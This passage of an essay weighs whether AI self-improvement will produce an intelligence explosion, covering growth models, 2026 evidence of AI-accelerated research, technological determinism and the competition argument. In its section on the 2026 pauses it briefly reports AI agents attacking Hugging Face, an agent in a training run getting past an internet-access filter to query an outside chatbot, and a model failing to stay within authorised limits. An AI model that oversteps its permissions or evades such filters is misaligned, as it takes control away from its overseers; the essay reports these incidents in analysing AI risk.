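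The correction is sound, but it changes the mathematics less than one might expect. If constant effort had produced exponential growth, β would be zero. In the figures from Bloom and his colleagues, effort rose eighteen-fold while chips went through about 21 doublings, so each doubling made the next percentage improvement about 14 per cent harder. If λ is 1, β is 0.19 and the growth exponent, r, is 1.8, compared with 2 in Bostrom's version. In an idealised model where chips did all the research on better chips, growth would still be explosive, but it would take about a quarter longer to reach infinity.

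Falling productivity therefore stops the loop only if it falls fast enough to cancel the growth of the workforce. It did so in one of Thorstad's other examples. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields dropped by 15 per cent, so research productivity fell by almost half. For λ to exceed β, yields would have had to rise by more than 88 per cent over those twenty years. They rose by less than that, so there would have been no explosion even if better crops could have done agricultural research.

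The historical record therefore contains examples on both sides. The chip figures call for further caution because the effort that rose eighteen-fold included laboratories and equipment as well as people, whereas an AI workforce supplies only labour.

### Estimates for AI research

The outcome depends on how fast AI research itself runs out of ideas. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have tried to estimate this and find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fit an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

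Their finding shifts the odds in the direction they claim, but nearly everyone in this debate already assumes that β is above zero. The models Ord discusses, including a recent one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, have falling returns built in and can still produce an explosion. Rising costs don't settle the question either, since the cost of a unit of progress in chips also rose for decades.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader case against an imminent explosion in a guest post published on Noahpinion in September. He interprets OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also expects diminishing returns, with each gain in capability producing a smaller gain in research speed, and thinks continued acceleration would require exponentially more money and computing power. In a later post, he argued that swarms of AI agents are less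 effective than many people believe. This matters for λ because a larger AI workforce adds little if the agents mostly repeat one another's work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem within three years. He thinks both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and that computers can check the results in both. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about fifty times as much per week as a person.

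The comparison with mathematics holds for parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster or raising a score on a test. It's less clear for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to learn which choice was right. Patel's factor of fifty is also a figure for one researcher. If a tenth of a project's time is spent on things that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish, doing everything else fifty times faster makes the whole project only about 8.5 times faster.

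### Scarce computing power

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Ord's equation multiplies computing power by efficiency and treats the result as a workforce, so it has no separate term for experiments. A company with enough chips for only a hundred test runs a month would still be limited to a hundred if it had ten times as many researchers. It would make faster progress if the larger workforce chose better experiments or learned more from each one.

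Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, works out how much better choices can achieve. His researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r is worth testing (this r has nothing to do with the growth exponent). With probability β, a measure of intelligence here, the researcher picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of testing something productive is

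β + (1 − β) · r

A perfect researcher has an intelligence, β, of 1 and always succeeds. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, a researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the perfect researcher is about five times faster. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of ten. In general, the limit is the ratio between the two researchers' levels of intelligence.

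Luuk also simulated tests that took a hundred times longer, as experiments in the physical world might. Even the perfect researcher then needed 902 units of time to make all the available discoveries, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick. Intelligence reduced the number of wasted tests but not the time each test took.

This result comes partly from the assumptions that each researcher tests one hypothesis at a time and that none can invent a quicker test or a way to get the same information with fewer resources. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. A software improvement that halves the computation needed to train a model lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, which relieves some of the shortage. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a test on a large model can take weeks and a lot of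 hardware. The bottleneck's severity depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research AI performs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Around 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration, in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

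That is a remarkable change in six months, but the index measures who does the work. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model any sooner if those tasks weren't causing the delay.

Measuring the speed-up for individual people has proved difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported on its experiments with open-source software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later round, AI use cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the original group and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but the uncertainty range of both estimates included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would have benefited most were often missing from the experiment.

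Self-reports give much higher figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when METR's experiment found that it slowed developers down. Both results could be right because the two groups were different, but people may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. Also in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

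Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate from code output how much coding agents had increased researchers' productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa calculated from standard economic models that the agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

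The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They had expected acceleration to be difficult because of diminishing returns and because progress depends so much on computing power.

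Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed the company's models improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

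The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but did not think they could explain why it lasted. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models probably explain some of the progress since 2024. But the first ones appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't easily account for a further acceleration a year later.

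People had earlier disputed whether the acceleration was real. In the spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump to Claude Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Later models make the acceleration harder to dismiss as one outlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Without unreleased models, the estimate was lower, at 1.7. Naam, who wrote in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, could not have seen those models.

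A doubling at Anthropic need not mean a doubling across the industry. The best score on Epoch's public index has risen at a fairly steady pace since late 2024. One company can speed up by catching up with its rivals. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify. But METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

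Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Though believable, these reasons don't help outsiders check the figure of 80 per cent. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

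Anthropic's assessments changed over the same months. Its safety policy contains a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and in an August report the company said its models had not reached it. METR judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in late September the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models, while a document dated the day before said that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the later one is partly a forecast.

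The size of the effect also fits what Thorstad says about bottlenecks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If the estimate were accurate for tasks that had made up 55 per cent of the work, and AI gave no help with the rest, the company would move about twice as fast. Even if AI did those tasks infinitely fast, the company would move only about 2.2 times as fast. Any large further gain would have to come from AI taking over more of the work.

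### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A doubling of pace is evidence that AI helps with AI research. It is much weaker evidence that r is above 1, because progress would speed up while AI took over the work even if the feedback loop was bound to fade.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.9, then r is 0.8 and there can be no explosion. If AI efficiency was doubling every year under human researchers, and AI then replaced them with a workforce ten times as large, duplicated effort would limit the initial speed-up to a factor of five. Efficiency would rise 14-fold in the first year instead of twofold. Growth would slow by about 13 per cent with each doubling, because ideas would run out faster than the workforce grew. It would take almost six years for growth to fall back to its old pace, and by then efficiency would have risen about 3,000-fold.

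Someone living through the first year of this would find it hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion. This is an awkward result for both sides. Believers can't treat the acceleration of 2026 as proof that growth will feed itself, and sceptics who show that r is below 1 have not shown that progress will be slow. (The real process would probably be less abrupt, since AI has been taking over the work gradually, and software may not have room for a 3,000-fold improvement.)

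Some critics go further and deny that AI self-improvement lasts beyond the first few steps. In late 2025, El Louadi claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He added that people had conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had independently proposed and implemented a new kind of architecture.

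His evidence for the levelling off is poor. He cites OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose scores stopped rising after a few additional steps of reasoning, but a model that spends more steps on a question isn't building a better model. He also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already getting most questions right, so the gains had to shrink. He calculated the line of "observed" progress in his chart by using a scaling law to predict the fall in error from the growth of computing power, so the line would have stayed smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research.

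The events of 2026 count against his general claim. Anthropic used each generation of Claude to help build the next, and the help appears to have grown. Staff reported about twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of algorithms, data or computing power that would block progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in the finding about shortages because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The public can't examine the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

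A narrower version of El Louadi's claim still holds, since he was writing about sustained improvement without human direction, which nobody has demonstrated. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI still couldn't develop the model that would replace it, but might before long.

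### Observations that would move each side

The best evidence will come once AI does nearly all the research at some company. Until then, AI's growing share of the work can explain a rising pace of progress. If the pace kept rising for several generations of models after that point, while computing power grew no faster than before, sceptics would have to concede that returns to research were high enough to make growth self-sustaining. If Claude came to lead 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and progress stayed at about twice its old rate, that would count against self-sustaining growth. Either a bottleneck would be holding progress back, or ideas would be running out about as fast as the AI workforce grew.

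Data from other companies would help test whether Anthropic was merely catching up. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over the years and asked its competitors to do the same. The case that AI caused the speedup would be much stronger if several companies had sped up at about the time they started to rely on AI for research, with later adopters speeding up later. It would be weaker if they had all sped up together regardless of how much they used AI.

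A company could also randomly assign some of its research teams its newest model and the rest an older one. This would avoid the problem with staff surveys, but the teams would have to work separately for months, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to want that. The experiment would need to include work whose results are hard to check. A large advantage on coding tasks and none in choosing research directions would support Naam, while a similar advantage in both would support Patel.

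Generation time may be the easiest quantity to follow. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. He also asked Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If every developer followed such a rule, the time for a full round could not shrink to zero. By Ord's proof, the loop could then have no mathematical singularity, although growth might still be faster than exponential. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the wait. Outsiders also can't verify when companies start and finish their models, and without audited dates they can't tell whether the rounds are getting shorter.

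## Technological determinism and the claim of inevitability

A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model makes sense only if people can decide how fast AI develops. Those who call the singularity inevitable deny this, or at least deny that such decisions matter in the long run. They draw on technological determinism, the older view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, and that human choice makes little difference.

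### Forms of determinism

The definition combines a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does, and people often accept only one of them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats Senator Bernie Sanders as a determinist because he spoke of AI as a force acting on Americans from outside in a video lecture of October 2025. But Sanders also proposed a 32-hour week and much higher taxes on the wealthy to keep AI from ruining people's lives. Altman similarly called the coming changes unstoppable in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", then proposed taxing companies and land so that everyone would share in the gains. Both men treat the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable but believe politics can change its effects.

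Many scholars divide technological determinism into hard and soft versions. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a definition in which hard determinism makes technology a necessary or sufficient condition for social change, while soft determinism makes it a key factor that may help change along. Hardly anyone would reject the soft version, but it does not support the inevitability claim, which is about whether the technology will exist at all.

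In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of technological determinism. On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever anyone wants. On the normative account, technology seems to run by itself because a society has put efficiency and productivity above its ethical and political aims. On the unintended-consequences account, people do choose, but they can't foresee where their choices will lead. Bimber thought only the nomological account should be called technological determinism. A society that puts efficiency first could change its priorities, and a future that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

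Writers on the singularity have used all these accounts. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is nomological. Vinge's horizon is mostly about consequences nobody can foresee. The argument from competition, the best argument for inevitability, is closer to the normative account, except that rivals punish any society that changes its priorities.

In 2008, Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, classified technological determinism by how people use it. Managers use it to justify decisions, for example by telling staff that new machines have made redundancies unavoidable. Historians use it as a working method when they start with the available machines and ask what those machines made possible. Scholars also use the term to describe other people's views, and some critics use the idea to warn that large technical systems have escaped public control. Wyatt complained that determinism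 "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use", in a passage reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019). She also thought scholars couldn't simply wait for it to disappear, because so many people outside universities believe it.

### The constructivist reply

Most scholars of technology now prefer social constructivism, the view that people's interests, conflicts and agreements decide which technologies succeed and what form they take. The usual example is the bicycle. In the 1880s, makers sold bicycles with an enormous front wheel, which athletic young men liked, alongside lower, safer ones for people who wanted to avoid falls. Nobody at the time could be sure which design would win. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, by the philosopher Philip Brey, explains that on this view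 innovation does not follow a straight line from theory to application to use.

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, applies constructivism to AI. He starts from the premise that people make every technology for economic, political, personal or cultural purposes. He therefore argues that describing general AI as the next stage of evolution hides the companies that direct its development and expect to benefit from it. He thinks they are using it to make the business corporation an authority over social life that voters can't hold to account. In his view, optimists and pessimists make the same mistake, because both usually assume that general AI is inevitable.

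Davis is right that no technology has ever developed without people, but this doesn't show that people could have stopped it. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to drive, yet no single driver can end the jam by choosing not to. The history of the bicycle is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that the bicycle could have been designed differently, but not that a country with steel tubes, rubber and good roads might easily have had no bicycles.

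Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that researchers' conclusions depend heavily on the scale they study. Researchers who look closely at the people involved find ideas, arguments and accidents, while those who study centuries find regular trends, such as Moore's Law or the return of the German and Japanese economies to roughly their pre-war path after 1945.

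Dafoe compares the two groups to scientists studying water. Some explain waves by the wind or by stones that people throw in. Another has noticed that water all over the world rises when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain how the Moon could pull on the sea. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for lack of a mechanism, though they could fairly ask for one. Determinists similarly need to explain the long-run trends they point to, because a trend may result from a force that resists human effort, or it may continue only because nobody has seriously tried to change it.

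Kurzweil observes that the price of computation kept falling through two world wars and the Great Depression, as if nothing people did could affect it. But none of these events was an attempt to stop computing, and funding during the Second World War paid for some of the first electronic computers. The trend might not survive a ban, even though it survived these events.

### Forecasts that leave room for choice

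Someone can think the singularity very likely without being a determinist, because a forecast can depend on what people decide to do. An eclipse prediction doesn't depend on human decisions, but a firm's sales forecast assumes that its factories will stay open. Most careful forecasts of AI resemble the sales forecast. Bostrom's estimate depends on current trends continuing, and Chalmers counts a refusal to build the machines among the "defeaters" that could prevent a singularity.

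Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast disaster without treating it as inevitable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They expect companies to build it if nobody intervenes. But they wrote the book to persuade governments to intervene, and they propose an international ban that would put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. Their campaign would be pointless if people's decisions couldn't change the outcome. Davis allows for exceptions when he says that the pessimists presume inevitability, and Yudkowsky and Soares are exceptions even though they are two of the best-known pessimists.

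Other writers do claim inevitability. In 1983, Vinge was more certain of the result than of how it would come about. Kurzweil goes further with the word "destiny", tying the singularity to the direction of the whole universe. Altman bases the word "unstoppable" on an exponential curve, but a curve that describes past effort can't by itself show that the effort will continue.

Mustafa Suleyman tries to give a more ordinary explanation in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini find that he alternates between treating exponential growth as part of the nature of technology and treating it as the result of demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. They think he ends up making technology "into a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate".

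If growth is in the nature of technology, no law can affect it, but if it comes from incentives, taxes, liability rules or a treaty might affect it a great deal. Suleyman called one chapter of the book "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", which makes sense only if the incentives can change. The incentive explanation is more plausible, but it supports inevitability only if nobody can change those incentives.

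### The argument from competition

Competition matters here because a law or a change of opinion in one country might alter incentives there, but rivals elsewhere would still have their own. The strongest version of the argument follows.

1. Superhuman AI is possible, and people who keep trying will eventually build it.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large economic or military advantage.
3. Nobody can reliably stop everyone else from building it.
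4. So somebody will build it.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture supports the first premise. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he also made his forecast conditional, he conjectured that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture has no deadline and concerns capabilities, not particular machines, so the end of Concorde doesn't refute it.

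Vinge supplied the other two premises in his 1993 paper. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. Fisher and Severini call this mechanism a "competition explosion" and add it to the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion that Chalmers described. Vinge still thought that people had the freedom to set the initial conditions, and that some ways of reaching the singularity would be less harmful than others.

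Dafoe turned the role of competition into a general theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism in 2015. Historians have an old saying that a new technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a useful technology for as long as its neighbours do. Once one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the others have to follow or lose their resources to it. This can happen even if nobody wants the technology, because groups that refuse it become weaker whatever their reasons.

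His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, Japan forgot how to make firearms and kept its feudal order, with the samurai at the top, for roughly two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

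Dafoe exaggerates how completely Japan gave up the gun. The historian David Howell has shown that farming villages in the Tokugawa period kept large numbers of firearms to drive off animals. But the case doesn't depend on how many guns Japan kept, because the gap between its weapons and Perry's was what mattered in 1853. Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and because it was surrounded by sea, it had more time than a country on the Asian steppe would have had.

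A second example, Britain's early electricity supply, is less convincing. It consisted of many small local systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's decentralised politics. Parliament set up the body that built the national grid in 1926, but Dafoe says that Britain kept the local systems until the Second World War, when the cost became too high. The change still fits economic selection, because a wasteful system gave way to a cheaper one, but it is little evidence of military pressure.

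Selection also doesn't easily explain how a technology begins. Perry's steamships put pressure on Japan because they already existed, whereas an AI that nobody has built puts no direct pressure on anyone. Dafoe's idea of "vicarious selection" partly answers this. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a plane to learn that the design is bad. Similarly, governments imagine losing a war and prepare for it. But a government can be wrong about the threat. Technology and Society notes that the United States began the Manhattan Project to outrace Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

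### Attacking the premises

The easiest way to reject the first premise is to deny that superhuman AI is possible, as Searle would. A more cautious critic can accept that it is possible but say it is too difficult, perhaps because research gets harder faster than machines can speed it up. Bostrom's completion conjecture doesn't settle this, because it is only a conjecture and puts no limit on how long the effort could take. In reply, Dafoe points out that discoveries in AI tend to come when computing becomes cheap enough to use them. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before they could afford to apply them widely. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try things out, so somebody is likely to find what the others missed. This is a good reason to think that no single genius or company is indispensable, but a weaker reason to think that every remaining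 problem will be solved.

The premise also assumes that people keep trying, as Bostrom states. A halt would end that effort, so anyone who uses the conjecture to argue that a halt is impossible is assuming what they need to prove. They must rely on the other two premises to show that the effort will continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second premise. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the first to build one gains nothing and dies with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no more reason to race than to be the first to release a plague. The usual reply is that not all developers believe it, and that each step toward superintelligence is profitable. For example, a better coding assistant earns money this year, whatever happens later.

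A simple game shows how much the risk matters. Suppose two developers each value the world as it is at 50. One who builds superintelligence alone gets 100 if nothing goes wrong, and the other gets 20. If both build it, each gets 60 on average. A disaster gives everyone 0 and is equally likely whether one or both build. The table gives the expected value to one developer.

| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both hold back | Both build | Hold back alone |
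|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 54 | 18 |
| 25% | 75 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 24 | 8 |

At a 10 per cent risk, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does, and both prefer the race to the present. At 25 per cent, each still does better by building, although both would be better off if neither did. At 60 per cent, each does better by doing the same as the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects, and belief in a race can be enough to start one. The payoffs are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values. Competition makes racing the only sensible choice when the risk seems low or moderate, but not when it seems high.

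Technology and Society quotes Amodei as saying in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. If he holds anything like the views in the middle row, he has a reason to keep building while asking for an agreement that would bind everyone, which is close to what he has done.

The third premise is the hardest to judge. Even if most developers are careful, only one needs to go ahead. If twenty could build superintelligence and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be only 12 per cent. But a treaty works by making their decisions depend on one another, and far fewer than twenty developers are at the frontier at present. They also need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers. Chip factories and data centres that use as much power as a city are difficult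 to hide.

A limit on chips gets weaker as software improves. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after ten years a developer could reach it with about a thousandth of the original amount, and inspectors would have to look for something much smaller than a giant data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to outlaw the publication of research on more efficient methods as well. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than one on chips alone, and much harder to verify. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. It would be reasonable to conclude that stopping everyone is very difficult, but the claim of inevitability is true only if stopping everyone is impossible, or so unlikely to last that the difference doesn't matter.

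### Technologies that people held back

People have slowed or abandoned many useful technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists several, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Her group has since collected more cases under the heading "resisted technological temptations". Grace argues that those who call valuable technologies unstoppable overlook how often people have held such technologies back.

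One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that she says causes about 500,000 deaths a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Other countries could have run their own trials, but nobody had brought a vaccine to market by the time the ban ended. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the competition argument, which says that if one country holds back from developing a technology, another will go ahead.

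People have refrained from human reproductive cloning without a single authority to enforce that restraint. Nobody has produced a verified human clone in the thirty years since scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to clone a person, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning. The technical obstacles have probably shrunk, since Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

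A human clone takes about twenty years to grow up and gives the country that made it no particular advantage. Supersonic airliners also offered little advantage. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde burned so much fuel that few routes could support it. A country without supersonic airliners loses some prestige and a few hours on each crossing. These cases count against the idea that people always build whatever they can, but not against the competition argument, because its second premise is false for technologies that offer so little advantage.

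Nuclear weapons are a better test, since their military value is clear. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats have all helped, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. So restraint can hold for decades against a strong incentive, at least when the technology depends on a scarce material such as enriched uranium. But this restraint began only after several countries had the bomb, so it limited the weapon's spread without preventing its invention. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that limiting the spread of superintelligence after someone has built it would be too late.

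There seems to be no clear example of a technology that was expected to give a decisive advantage and that several rivals could have built, but none did. This supports the competition argument, but less strongly than it appears to. People rarely know beforehand which technology will be decisive, and they cannot observe the importance of one that nobody built, so the cases that would count against the argument are missing from the record.

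### The pauses of 2026

Events at the AI companies in 2026 provide more direct evidence. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A month later an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

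OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, even in the middle of intense competition. It gave up time and probably revenue to do so. But it stopped because it could not control its own systems, much as a car maker halts production over faulty brakes, and it meant to start again once it had better safeguards. The competition argument is compatible with such pauses, because a company that releases a model it can't control may lose more than it gains.

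OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the chatbot incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Anthropic and Meta had also delayed some of their own work for safety reasons that year.

An earlier decision at Anthropic is stronger evidence for the competition argument than any of the pauses is against it. Until February, the company had promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then changed the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Vinge's mechanism would predict this change, since a company that stops alone loses most when its rivals are close behind, but the change was still Anthropic's choice.

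On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, the one step that didn't require others to slow down too. Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed with the general aim, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The heads of three rival companies would hardly have called for a slower pace if they had thought it impossible. But calling for a slowdown requires little of a company, and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November is a short delay for one that takes months to produce a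 model.

Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported his promise never to hold the industry back in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His refusal makes a slowdown much less likely while he is in office, but it does not make the singularity inevitable in the determinist's sense, because another president might choose differently. A determinist also has to argue that any president who slowed AI development would lose to China and that the next one would have to reverse the policy. There was some reason to doubt this in the same month, when the United States and China agreed, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to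 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks are a long way from a treaty, but the two governments would have little reason to hold them if coordination were impossible.

A much harder test would be whether a company or country would hold back when a rival was about to overtake it, and keep holding back afterwards. None of the pauses of 2026 clearly fit that description.

### Delay and prevention

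A determinist can describe every one of these cases as a delay. Japan eventually got modern guns, and supersonic airliners may return, since Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban on flying them over land. Human cloning might happen next year. But a claim of inevitability without a date can never be proved wrong if no amount of waiting counts against it. A delay of two centuries would also be nearly as good as prevention for people making decisions now.

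Whether delay must eventually give way depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. If a worldwide ban had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would be more likely than not to collapse within 35 years, and the chance would reach about 87 per cent after a century. Collapse would eventually be practically certain, which is probably what many people have in mind when they say that someone is bound to build it. If the yearly risk instead started at 2 per cent but halved every ten years, as inspectors improved and governments got used to the rules, the chance that the ban would ever collapse would be only about one in three. Cheaper computing would raise the risk over time and better enforcement would lower it, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

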